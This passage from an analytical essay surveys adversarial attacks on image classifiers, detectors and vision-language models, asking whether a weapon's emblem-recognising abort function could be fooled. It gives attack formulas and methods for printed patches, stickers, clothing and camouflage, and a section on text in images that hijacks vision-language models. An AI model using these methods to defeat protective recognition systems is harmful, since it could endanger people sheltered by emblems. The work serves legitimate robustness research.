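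*RobustBench* states that almost all the published defences researchers tested with AutoAttack were weaker than their inventors had reported. The RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 includes four defences from 2019 and 2020 that correctly classify 89 to 94 per cent of clean images but only 0 to 1.35 per cent under attack.

AutoAttack can also overestimate a defence's robustness. One defence from 2021 scored 71.3 per cent against AutoAttack, but only 64.2 per cent once attackers added images computed on the model its developers had started from. A defence from 2024 called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal values, seemed to raise the best CIFAR-10 score from 73.7 to 75.3 per cent. Attackers then used a smooth approximation of the suppression step, and the score fell to 73.1 per cent, slightly below that of the same network without MeanSparse. The same reversal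 occurred on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 labels.

A manufacturer's figure for how well an abort function resists attack would therefore be weak evidence until outsiders had tried to break that particular defence. The open code that Scholz and Galliott propose would allow them to try.

### Current scores and what they cost

Most papers on defences report a model's accuracy on clean and attacked images but not how well an undefended model would have done. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) made this comparison in July for all 186 defended models in four RobustBench rankings. The table gives Bunzel's averages and the best score under attack that RobustBench lists, both in per cent. The loss is in percentage points, relative to undefended models of the same or a similar design.

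| Images and limit on the change | Models | Mean, clean | Mean, attacked | Mean loss on clean images | Best, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.6 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 3.5 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 17.5 | 42.7 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 | 59.7 |

In the RobustBench tables for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, undefended models classify 0.00 per cent of attacked images correctly. Adversarial training improves greatly on this, but even the best ImageNet model listed misclassifies four attacked images in ten when the attack changes each pixel by at most 1.6 per cent of the brightness range.

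The averages include weak entries from 2018 and 2019, so they reflect several years of research more than the best current models. They are also slightly too favourable, because Bunzel uses the AutoAttack scores even where a later attack was more successful. The ImageNet comparison is the most reliable of the four because Bunzel found an undefended model of the same design for all 30 entries, whereas about half of the 186 had to be compared with a related design.

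RobustBench has no entry newer than 2024. It does not include the highest ImageNet score in these sources, the 71.0 per cent that Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 under AutoAttack with the same limit of 4/255.

How much a loss of 8.5 points matters depends on how often attacks occur. On average, the undefended ImageNet designs classify about 81.6 per cent of clean images correctly. Suppose they get every attacked image wrong and all errors are equally bad. Then the average defended model gives more correct answers than the average undefended one only if attackers have altered more than about 15 per cent of the images. If attacks on emblems were rarer than that, a hardened abort function with these scores would miss more emblems overall than an undefended one.

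Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate in bad weather. Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog. The undefended model classified 74.4 per cent correctly, and the three adversarially trained models between 22.0 and 38.8 per cent. Adversarial training improves average accuracy across many kinds of degraded image, but a weapon's seeker may have to work in conditions where it reduces accuracy, such as fog.

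### Whether scale brings robustness

Wang and colleagues reached 71.0 per cent, up from the previous record of about 59.6 per cent, by training a model with a billion multipliers on more than a billion images. Earlier robust models had at most about 200 million multipliers.

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this can go. They trained networks of different sizes on different numbers of artificial CIFAR-10 pictures and fitted the loss under attack to a formula:

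loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

N is the number of multipliers and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E stays constant. From this they estimate that accuracy under attack levels off near 90 per cent, and that reaching that level with current methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. Their own best network, which leads the CIFAR-10 ranking at 73.7 per cent, needed roughly a billionth as many operations. The estimate is fragile because it extrapolates over nine powers of ten, and a better training method would change it.

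In a small test, people also labelled only about 90 per cent of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. The attack had changed the rest of these tiny pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. Part of the shortfall in robust accuracy is therefore due to a flaw in the benchmark.

Zimmerli and colleagues studied how robustness changes with model size and the amount of training data, without adversarial training. They tested 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against changes that people can see: overlaid shapes, pasted objects, blur and noise, and drawings in place of photographs. None of these attacks used the model's gradients. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the change. It fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images, so the fitted line drops only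 from about 36 to 23 per cent over the whole range. For every tenfold increase in model size, it fell by 13.4 points. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two figures partly measure the same effect. The best model, DINOv2-G, whose developers had carefully selected its training images, had a rate of 10.3 per cent. Models trained on about 155 times as many images came close to that rate but did not match it.

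A model with high robust accuracy doesn't necessarily classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the classifiers confidently labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". They showed the pictures to 60 people, who chose between the two labels. Each classifier's labels matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them about 86 per cent of the time.

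The four results had to average about 50 per cent, because whenever two models give opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with the person. But none of the four was consistently the one that agreed with people. A comparison with 17 other robust models, which had played no part in making the pictures, is more informative. These models agreed with participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The models resist faint changes to ordinary photographs, but their boundaries between categories still differ from people's, and an attacker can look for images that fall between the two.

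### Models that read images and text together

A vision-language model uses one network to turn an image into numbers, then passes them with a written question to a language model, which answers in words. Such a model might seem well suited to an abort function, because an operator could ask it whether a building looks like a hospital even if it had no cross on its roof. It also gives attackers more options, because they can choose any sentence as the target answer and use PGD to raise the probability of each word in it.

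In *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (2025), McDonald, Lei and colleagues tested these models on 200 photographs that other researchers had altered, by up to 16/255, to fool two commercial chatbots, Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Those researchers had used several substitute models to make the changes. The changes also worked on two large models they had not been made for, so size alone did not protect them. Qwen-2.5-VL, with 72 billion multipliers, chose the right label out of 1,000 for 57.0 per cent of the clean photographs and 13.0 per cent of the altered ones. Llama-3.2-Vision, with 90 billion, fell from 63.5 to 27.0 per cent.

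A newer proposed defence is to let a model reason at length before it answers. According to McDonald and colleagues, earlier researchers tried this on the same photographs with OpenAI's o1, and the attack success rate fell only from 46 to 39 per cent. McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning helps only if the model can still make sense of the altered image. They compared how three versions of a smaller model, LLaVA, chose from 30 labels, first answering immediately and then after writing up to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning.

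The version without adversarial training improved from 38.0 to 44.5 per cent on the altered photographs, a lightly hardened version from 56.0 to 65.5, and a heavily hardened one from 62.0 to 73.0. Only the last two gains passed the strict statistical test the researchers chose. The first would have passed a more usual test, so undefended models more likely gain a smaller benefit than none. The heavily hardened version did as well on altered photographs as on clean ones, but it was less accurate on clean ones than the undefended version. A missile might also have too little time before impact to generate several hundred tokens of reasoning about each image.

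White-box attacks were harder to stop. McDonald and colleagues showed the models objects such as a football, and used PGD with a very large limit of 64/255 to make them misreport its shape, colour or texture. As a crude way to use more computation, they then repeated, up to five times in the prompt, an instruction that contradicted the answer the attacker wanted. The average number of steps to a successful attack rose from 6.2 to 7.4 for the undefended version, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the heavily hardened one. An attacker with a computer can easily run 63 steps. But the changes that made the hardened version answer "cube" had begun to turn the ball into a cube, which a person would also notice.

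Misleading writing in a scene is a separate danger, because these models can read text. McDonald and colleagues added a sentence to a photograph of baseball players, an insult followed by a refusal to answer, and altered the pixels by up to 16/255 to make the model repeat it. They instructed the model to describe only the parts of the image that were not text. The undefended version was easier to attack with this instruction than without it, and ended up repeating the sentence. The heavily hardened version was harder to attack with the instruction. They ran each test only twice, and every attack combined the words with computed pixel changes, so the experiment doesn't show what the words could have done alone. The effect of words alone matters most for a building, because anyone can paint a sentence on a roof without computing pixel changes.

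### Why editing pixels differs from painting a roof

To reproduce one of these faint attacks from the ground, an attacker would have to control every pixel the camera records. In the earlier example, the camera spreads a scene 350 metres wide over 1,000 pixels, so each pixel covers 35 centimetres. The attacker would have to paint the whole scene, including the roads and trees, in squares of that size, each lighter or darker than before by 1.6 per cent of the brightness range. The squares would have to line up with the camera's pixels. Once the missile had halved its distance, each square would fill four pixels and the pattern would no longer be the one the attacker had computed. A passing cloud would also change the brightness by more than the paint did.

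The limit on contrast also doesn't apply to paint, so a seeker with a robust accuracy of zero might still recognise a cross that had been tampered with, while one that scored 71 per cent might miss it because of a single poster.

The scores also come from classifiers that label one photograph at a time, usually with the object large and near the middle. A detector has to find a small cross in a wide scene, and it receives a new image many times a second. ImageNet's 1,000 labels include neither a hospital nor a protective emblem.

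## The stop-sign experiments of 2017 and 2018

Scholz and Galliott based their confidence in detectors on one paper from a debate about stop signs. The debate ran from July 2017 to the end of 2018 and began shortly before the sticker experiment that Scholz and Galliott criticised.

### Distance as a defence

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and two colleagues at the University of Illinois tested whether printed attacks could fool a car that sees a sign from many distances (*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, 2017). They cropped the stop signs out of 100 photographs and altered the signs with three standard attacks so that the detector YOLO would miss them. They allowed far larger changes than usual, up to 51 on the 255-point scale of pixel values in the one-step attack. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them.

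From 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65 per cent of the unaltered prints and 29 per cent of those altered by a repeated attack. From 1.5 metres it found 28 and 27 per cent, so the fine pattern added by the attack had almost no effect, although this comparison is weak because YOLO missed most of the unaltered prints too. The researchers also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and otherwise gave similar results for altered and unaltered prints. The researchers concluded that a car could usually identify a sign correctly by taking a majority vote over its video frames.

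Some patterns weakened with distance, but a coarser one, which the team had computed to fool a sign classifier, worked better from further away. YOLO found printed signs with this pattern 70 per cent as often as unaltered ones at 0.5 metres, but only 23 per cent as often at 1.5 metres. This test used only 30 signs.

The team had computed each pattern for a single stored image, so nothing in the calculation favoured patterns that survive a change of view. Within days, Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, published a reply from the company OpenAI. An ordinary attack on a photograph of a cat failed after a zoom of only 0.2 per cent, but Athalye could also make one that kept working as the picture shrank, grew and turned. Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the method, which other researchers call expectation over transformation:

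minimise over d the average over t of L(t(x + d), y′)

Here y′ is the false label the attacker wants, and t is a random change of view, such as a new scale, angle or position. At each step the program picks several views at random, calculates the slopes for each and adjusts the pixel values in the average direction. Averaging tends to cancel out changes that help at only one scale and reinforce those that help at many.

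Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world* reported the disagreement that July. Goodfellow told Quartz that the Illinois figures showed attacks that "do clearly interfere" with the detector. Forsyth, one of the four Illinois researchers, said the correct conclusion was that "more research is needed". Athalye's cat had fooled a classifier, so it remained unclear whether anyone could make a robust attack on a detector.

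### Stickers on a real sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, also averaged over many views, but used photographs of real signs as well as simulated changes. Their program looked for the pattern d that minimises

λ × size(M·d) + N + average over i of L(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·d), y′)

The photographs xᵢ show stop signs at various distances and angles and in different light. The mask M confines the pattern to the area of the stickers, and Tᵢ shifts and tilts the pattern to fit the sign in each photograph. The first term keeps the change small, and λ sets the weight of that term. N penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

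The team attacked two small classifiers that it had trained itself, one on 17 kinds of American sign and the other on German signs plus the American stop sign. It put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 metres away. The first classifier labelled all 15 photographs "speed limit 45", and the second labelled 12 of them "speed limit 80". Some of these results were close. In one position, the first classifier gave "speed limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. The team then filmed the sign from a car, starting about 76 metres away, and tested every tenth frame. The first classifier gave the label the team intended in 84.8 per cent of these frames, and the second did so in 87.5 per cent.

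*Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) reports reproducing the result, with the first classifier giving the intended false label for 95.6 per cent of images. But in the original tests the team had cropped every image to the sign by hand. With looser, partly random crops, the share of images given the intended label fell to 70 per cent for the first classifier and 60 per cent for the second. Most of the remaining images were given other wrong labels.

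### The same signs in front of detectors

In October the Illinois researchers ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the sticker team's photographs and videos. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) reports that both detectors found every altered sign in the published photographs, and that in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The paper gives no frame counts because the researchers thought the effect too strong to need a statistical test.

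They attributed the difference to cropping. When a sign is tightly cropped and resized, a classifier receives nearly the same image from any distance. A detector's boxes are seldom exact, so the pattern's position varies slightly from box to box. The two classifiers also worked on images only 32 pixels square, in which a few altered pixels have a large effect. YOLO uses an area of at least 64 by 64 pixels for each prediction and also uses the sign's surroundings.

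Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet built a physical object that fooled a detector. Their experiment could not have shown that detectors were immune, because the stickers were designed to fool a small sign classifier. Showing them to YOLO was therefore a transfer attack on a model with a different design, training images and task.

Scholz and Galliott cite this paper for the charge that the sticker team confused detectors with classifiers, but the paper says the team had not intended to attack a detector and presents the comparison with a detection system as its own interpretation. The conference version of the sticker paper excludes detectors from its scope. In a comment on Light Blue Touchpaper's *Three Paper Thursday*, the sticker team wrote that it had never claimed to fool detectors and had cleared up the misunderstanding with Lu's group.

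### Attacks computed for detectors

By December 2017 both groups had fooled a detector. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, three of the four Illinois researchers (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) computed patterns that lowered Faster R-CNN's highest stop-sign score, averaged over frames from many videos. When they edited the patterns into other frames digitally, the detector missed nearly every sign. Two of the three patterns had little effect once printed. The third, a much more conspicuous pattern, cut detection to 78 of 209 frames (37 per cent), compared with 151 of 205 (74 per cent) for an unaltered sign nearby.

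Distance again made a large difference. In the far and middle-distance frames combined, Faster R-CNN detected the altered sign 16 per cent of the time and the unaltered one 65 per cent. In the near frames the figures were 81 and 91 per cent. The unaltered sign was smaller, which probably made it harder to detect, so the comparison may understate the pattern's effect. Attempts to confine the pattern to a small sticker mostly failed.

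In the same month, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) did better with stickers. Their *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* described a stop sign that YOLO v2 detected only from close up. Robohub's *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* describes a video in which YOLO missed the sign in almost all frames. The full method and frame counts followed in 2018.

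*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes three changes the group had made. First, the new loss was the highest stop-sign probability in any box, and each step of the attack tried to lower that maximum. This was necessary because YOLO v2 divides an image into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all, and it reports the sign if even one box exceeds the threshold. Second, the program placed the sign at a random position and angle in every round, because the group's first patterns had failed as soon as the sign moved within the image, as Lu and colleagues had predicted. Third, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels made the patterns smoother, so that they worked from further away.

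The group tested a poster that covered the whole sign and, separately, a pair of rectangular stickers on a real sign. It filmed each from about nine metres until the sign left the picture. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector did not report a stop sign.

| Attack and setting | YOLO v2, the model attacked | Faster R-CNN, by transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% (202 of 236) | 85.9% (189 of 220) |
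| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% (156 of 215) | 40.2% (84 of 209) |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0% (210 of 247) | 58.9% (146 of 248) |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5% (146 of 230) | 18.9% (47 of 249) |

The paper gives no comparable count for an unaltered sign, so the detectors might have missed the sign in some of these frames anyway. Faster R-CNN also used a confidence threshold of 80 per cent for reporting a detection, which made misses more likely.

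An independent experiment from April 2018 avoids both problems. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) attacked the detector Faster R-CNN by pushing the labels of all its proposed boxes towards a wrong answer at once. They changed only the red part of the sign, so that people could still read the white lettering. In a car park, they stood each printed sign beside a real one and drove towards the pair from about 60 metres, counting any detection with at least 30 per cent confidence. The detector found the real sign in every frame of three videos, but found the three altered signs in only one frame out of 1,217.

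The patterns that achieved this were easy to see. In indoor tests from 15 positions up to 12 metres away, the conspicuous patterns caused errors at 73 to 93 per cent of the positions, while fainter versions caused errors at only 13 to 53 per cent.

### A different model, distance or background

The ShapeShifter patterns worked unevenly against other detectors. Chen and colleagues ran seven other detectors on photographs of the same printed signs, taken from the 15 indoor positions. With one of the three patterns, six of the seven detected the stop sign in all 15 photographs and the seventh detected it in 12. With another pattern, some detectors missed the sign in most photographs, and the totals ranged from one detection to 15.

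Later patterns transferred better to other detectors, at least when they were computed on certain models. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, attacked YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN with stickers that covered 20 to 25 per cent of the sign. Their method disturbed the network's internal values for the sign as well as lowering the final score. Outdoors, stickers computed on Faster R-CNN hid the sign from four other detectors in 58 to 78 per cent of frames. Stickers computed on YOLO v3 mostly hid it in less than 20 per cent.

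The scene around the sign also affected the attack's success. One sticker hid a sign on a pole from YOLO v3 in 92.4 per cent of frames indoors but only 53 per cent outdoors. When the researchers removed the pole, the outdoor figure rose to 76.6 per cent. The detector had evidently learned to associate stop signs with roadside poles, which supports Lu and colleagues' argument that context helps a detector. But attackers can allow for context by computing their patterns on realistic street scenes instead of random backgrounds. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the share of frames in which the sign stayed hidden rose from 31 to 53 per cent for YOLO v3 and from 43 to 67 per cent for Faster R-CNN.

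Distance affected the hiding and appearing attacks in opposite ways. Zhao and colleagues' hiding stickers worked in 89 per cent of frames at 20 to 25 metres but in 70 per cent at 10 to 15 metres. Their poster, which made YOLO v3 report a stop sign where there was none, worked in over 98 per cent of frames at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day, and less well from far away or at a sharp angle. In road tests at 6 and 30 kilometres an hour, both kinds of attack succeeded in 60 to 81 per cent of frames. Eykholt and colleagues tested a less developed version of the appearing attack by filming copies of a sticker on a wall or cupboard from within three metres. The stickers produced false stop signs in 25 to 79 per cent of frames, depending on the video.

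If emblems behaved the same way, a weapon would tend to recognise a disguised cross late in its approach, while a false cross would become more convincing as the weapon came closer. Detection depends on the size of the object in the image, so the short distances in the experiments correspond to longer ones for a larger emblem. Through the same camera, a stop sign 76 centimetres wide at 25 metres looks as large as a ten-metre roof cross at about 330 metres. A missile flying at 250 metres a second would cover that distance in 1.3 seconds, which might be too little time to turn away.

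### What this does to the weapons paper

Lu and colleagues were right that an attack on a classifier doesn't show that a detector will fail, since Eykholt's group had to change its method to fool a detector. They were also right that distance matters. Their statement that nobody had fooled a detector with a physical object was out of date within about two months, partly because of their own work. The majority vote they proposed would have failed with the attacked detector in every row of the table above and in all three car-park videos. It would still have helped Faster R-CNN outdoors, where that detector found the sign in about 60 per cent of frames with the poster and 81 per cent with the stickers.

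Scholz and Galliott cite a survey from January 2018, so they finished their paper after both groups had published attacks on detectors. They still relied on the October result and overstated it. They say Lu and colleagues found "no errors" using the sticker team's set-up and in live trials, but the October paper contains no new trials. It runs different models on the sticker team's pictures. The conference version of the sticker paper, which Galliott and Scholz cited later in 2018, mentions that an improved attack works on detectors.

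Their doubt about a "universal defeat" for detectors is still defensible if universal means every model, distance and kind of light, because none of these attacks achieved that. But an enemy would only need to fool the detector in one type of weapon, in most frames, until the weapon could no longer turn away. If the open code that Scholz and Galliott propose included the trained model, an attacker would have the access that Chen and colleagues had, and would not need to rely on transfer.

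None of these experiments used a red cross. The detectors had learned to recognise 80 kinds of everyday object, including stop signs but no protective emblem. Scholz and Galliott assumed that a stop sign resembles a red cross closely enough for the October result to be reassuring. If they were right, the later experiments, in which detectors missed the sign, are just as much a reason for concern.

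## Printed patches, clothing and vehicle paint in controlled tests

People bend and turn, and a car looks different from every side, so an attacker who wants to hide them must allow for many more changes in appearance than with a flat, rigid stop sign. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 show that this is possible, mostly at a range of a few metres and against detectors that the attacker knows in full.

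### Computing a pattern that survives printing

The method is still based on expectation over transformation, a technique from 2017 that averages over random changes of view. In Yuan and Zhang's *AdvScene* (2026), the program starts each step by making eight altered copies of a picture with the patch in it. It rotates each copy by up to 20 degrees, shifts it by up to 12 pixels, resizes it to between 0.7 and 1.25 times its original size, and changes its brightness, contrast and colour by up to a quarter. It also adds blur, noise and file compression. It then adjusts the patch in the direction that works best on average over the eight copies, and repeats the whole process up to 5,000 times.

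The quantity it minimises also includes the kinds of penalty used in the stop-sign attacks. One measures how far the patch's colours are from a palette of 30 that a printer can reproduce. Another discourages abrupt detail. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, write it as

sum over i and j of √( (p(i, j) − p(i+1, j))² + (p(i, j) − p(i, j+1))² )

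where p(i, j) is the value of one pixel of the patch and the other two values are those of its neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, a white pixel next to two black ones adds 1.41 to the penalty, and a pixel that differs from both neighbours by 0.1 adds only 0.14. From further away, each camera pixel covers several printed dots and averages them. A fine black and white chequerboard turns grey, while broad blocks of colour keep their contrast.

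Yuan and Zhang compared these techniques. Without the simulated views, a patch had almost no effect once the camera left its original position. Turning, shifting and resizing the picture gave most of the benefit, while blur or camera noise alone gave almost none. The penalties for colour and detail made little difference. But the comparison used computer-generated views instead of printed patches, so it can't show how much printable colours help on paper.

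To design a pattern for clothing or a vehicle, the program wraps it round a three-dimensional model and renders it from many sides. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, also shifted the pattern at random on the model so that it would still work on bodies of different shapes. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, addressed a problem with distant cars, which fill so few pixels that the program obtains gradients for only scattered points of the paintwork. They copied each gradient to nearby points on the same surface.

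The other problem is that two views may require opposite changes to the same point. The program therefore starts with the view in which the detector still recognises the car best, and removes from each later gradient the part that overlaps with earlier ones. For example, if the first view requires a change of (1, 0) to two values and the second requires (−0.5, 1), the program changes the second to (0, 1) so that it no longer undoes half of the first. With both corrections, the detector's score for finding the painted car in simulation fell from 11.8 to 2.2 per cent.

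### People in front of a camera

Zhang and colleagues printed their texture on cloth and made the cloth into a shirt and trousers. Two people wore the outfit and turned in a circle 4 metres from the camera. The researchers had full knowledge of the target detector, Faster R-CNN. In 96 per cent of the video frames, it drew no correct box round the wearer with a confidence above 0.5. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 128 frames. When the wearers faced the camera or turned their backs to it, the average failure rate over several distances was 99 per cent. The pattern itself caused the failures, since in digital tests a random texture on the same clothes hardly affected the detector.

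Smaller patterns were less effective. Bagley and colleagues placed life-size cardboard figures of six celebrities in a laboratory and showed the patches on a screen in front of them, so that each patch had the same position and size. They attacked YOLOv2 with full knowledge of the model and tested the patches from 2 to 9 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down. They reported the detector's average score instead of a success rate. The patches lowered this score at most positions, but the effect tended to fade with distance and was erratic, with large differences between neighbouring positions. In a separate trial with real people, the patches usually failed when the wearer turned or moved.

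The same patches worked poorly against detectors with other designs. The team measured its digital results by average precision, a score from 0 to 100 per cent that reflects how many objects a detector finds and how many of its reports are false, over a range of thresholds. The team's two patches cut this score to 16 and 22 per cent for YOLOv2, but only to 71 and 69 per cent for Faster R-CNN. In the physical set-up, the researchers also tried detectors they had not attacked directly, and wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported".

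Two papers from April 2026 try to solve this problem. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, attack several parts of a detector at once. Their loss function lowers the confidence of each box, moves the boxes off the person, and interferes with the step that discards overlapping boxes. They computed patches using each of eight detectors and tested them digitally on all eight. On one collection of pedestrian photographs, average precision was below 45 per cent in all 64 pairings. The paper's text and table contradict each other on which detector in each pair was the target, so readers can't tell from the results which detectors resisted best.

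Yan and colleagues printed a patch 24 centimetres square and tested it on a person standing 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, either facing it or turned 30 degrees to each side. They ran 20 trials for each of the nine combinations. The paper reports high success rates, especially from the front, but does not name the detector used in this test, so it is unclear whether the patch had to transfer. Even the longest distance, 1.5 metres, is very short for a surveillance camera, let alone a weapon.

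In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed a single patch against two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, adjusting the weight of each during the computation. They then tested the patch digitally on SSD, a detector they had not used to compute it. On a standard collection of everyday photographs, SSD's average precision was 32 per cent with the computed patch and 52 per cent with a plain white one. Both patches cover part of the object, so the 20-point difference is due to the pattern. Few papers include this control. The paper's physical evidence is limited to example photographs of people and vehicles, and it gives no physical success rate.

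### Painted cars

Liang and colleagues painted a simulated Audi with a pattern designed using full knowledge of the target detector, YOLOv3. They viewed the car from all sides in steps of 2 degrees, from eight heights and at five distances between 5 and 15 metres. At 10 metres, YOLOv3's average precision for the car fell from 90 to 2 per cent. The pattern also worked against five detectors that had not been used to design it, which scored between 90 and 98 per cent on the ordinary car and between 6 and 28 per cent on the painted one.

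The pattern worked least well when the camera was level with the car, where the score was 12.5 per cent, because the unpatterned tyres were visible. From higher up, the paint filled more of the view and the score was close to zero. If emblem detectors also rely on surroundings, repainting a cross might not hide it while other familiar features remain in view.

The team's real-world test used a 1:24 scale model car, about 20 centimetres long, with the pattern printed on it. The researchers photographed it from all sides, at three heights and three distances, and found the detector harder to fool than in the simulation. They did not test the pattern on a full-size car.

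### Losses in print and over distance

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured how much weaker an attack becomes when its patches are printed. They computed patches for a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant, with full knowledge of the detector, and photographed the objects from 0.5 metres. YOLOv3's average confidence was 0.96 without a patch. It fell to 0.55 when the team added the patches digitally, but only to 0.88 when they printed the patches and stuck them on. For Faster R-CNN, the figures were 0.98, 0.77 and 0.93.

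With a reporting threshold of 0.5, none of the printed patches would have hidden an object, because the lowest confidence in the ten printed cases was 0.58, for the cup. YOLOv3's confidence for the potted plant was slightly higher with the printed patch (0.87) than without it (0.81).

The researchers blame colour and noise. They used an industrial printer that costs about $35,000, yet 99 per cent of the pixels in photographs of the printed patches differed from the digital version. In photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart, 78 per cent of the pixels differed. These counts include differences of a single step in brightness, which makes the problem look worse than it is. The researchers also took their attacks from a public software library and used its default settings. The experiment is better evidence about ready-made attacks than about a determined attacker, since Zhang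 and colleagues' printed clothes still worked in almost every frame.

Biton and colleagues project the patch instead of printing it, and compute it in the scene. A projector throws a pattern on the object, a camera photographs the result, and the program adjusts the pattern until the detector fails. They demonstrated this outdoors on a parked car and a stop sign. The method requires a stationary object with a suitable surface, preferably a pale one, and a projector with a clear line of sight. The white background of an emblem would be suitable, but the projector would have to stay in place and outshine the daylight.

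Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of printed patches in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They designed 30 patches with full knowledge of various detectors, then took 540 frames of them with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, from angles of up to 90 degrees to either side and at five levels of light. The attacks weakened with distance, as average precision for detecting people rose from about 60 per cent at close range to 85 per cent at 9 metres. They also weakened in brighter light, and were strongest within about 30 degrees of straight ahead. Each patch appeared in only 18 frames, so the test could cover few combinations of distance, angle and light for any one patch.

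Liang and colleagues found the opposite with their model car. The detector did worse as the camera moved away. They attributed this mainly to the detector's general weakness with small objects. Bagley and colleagues likewise found that scores fell with distance for cardboard figures without a patch. Distance blurs the pattern but also makes the object harder to detect, and researchers can separate the two effects only by also testing an unaltered object at the same distance.

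### Mapping where a fixed patch works

Photographing a patch from every possible position would take too long, so Yuan and Zhang calculate the results instead. They photograph a real scene from many positions and turn it into a three-dimensional model made of small, semi-transparent blobs of colour. They then attach the patch to a surface in the model and render the scene from any position. They map all the combinations of camera position, direction and zoom at which the attack succeeds, and call this the patch's operational envelope.

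To check the method, the researchers printed patches for seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each. They attacked a classifier that they knew in full. The table gives the percentage of photographs in which the classifier returned the label they had chosen.

| Distance | Less than 15° off centre | 15° to 45° | More than 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
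| Under 1 m | 62.6 | 30.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7 | 49.0 | 66.9 |
| Over 3 m | 24.7 | 20.2 | no figure |

The average success rate over all photographs was 45.3 per cent, and the three-dimensional method predicted 46.0. The usual shortcut, distorting a flat picture of the patch and pasting it into the image, predicted 59.9 per cent for close, slanting views, where the actual rate was 0.2. The 66.9 per cent at 1 to 3 metres does not fit the general decline with angle, perhaps because the photographs in different cells showed different objects.

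The averages match closely, but the method overestimated success rates beyond 3 metres. It predicted 42 and 35 per cent, while the photographs gave 25 and 20. Yuan and Zhang therefore based their main conclusions on shorter distances.

They then tested patches in 59 scenes built around single objects and 28 street scenes with traffic signs, rendering 2,457 views of each. Attacks that aimed at a particular false label worked best near the camera position they were computed for, and success dropped sharply as the camera moved away. Attacks meant to hide an object from two newer detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, worked over a wider range of positions but also faded. In the street scenes, the range was lopsided because a car passes a sign on one side, so its camera views the sign at an ever steeper angle. Larger patches were more effective but failed under the same conditions.

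The range is narrow partly because the team computed each patch from a single photograph, with simulated changes of view. The group that put stickers on stop signs in 2017 used real photographs from many positions, and an attacker who did the same might get a wider range. The team checked its predictions against printed patches only for a classifier, so its maps for detectors remain predictions.

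### Defences and attacks designed around them

Many defences search an image for a likely patch and remove it before the image reaches the detector. Some smooth out abrupt changes between pixels or mask unusually busy areas. Others use a second network trained to recognise patches. Another approach limits the unusually large values that patches tend to produce inside the detector.

Zheng and colleagues compared nine such defences on digital images, with 94 kinds of patch and 11 detectors. Without a defence, the average precision for people was 31 per cent. The best three raised it to about 76 per cent. One of these, PAD, took about 30 seconds per image, which is far too long for a weapon in flight. In the physical test, PAD also misidentified people as patches and removed them. An abort function with the same fault might remove the red cross from the image instead of detecting it.

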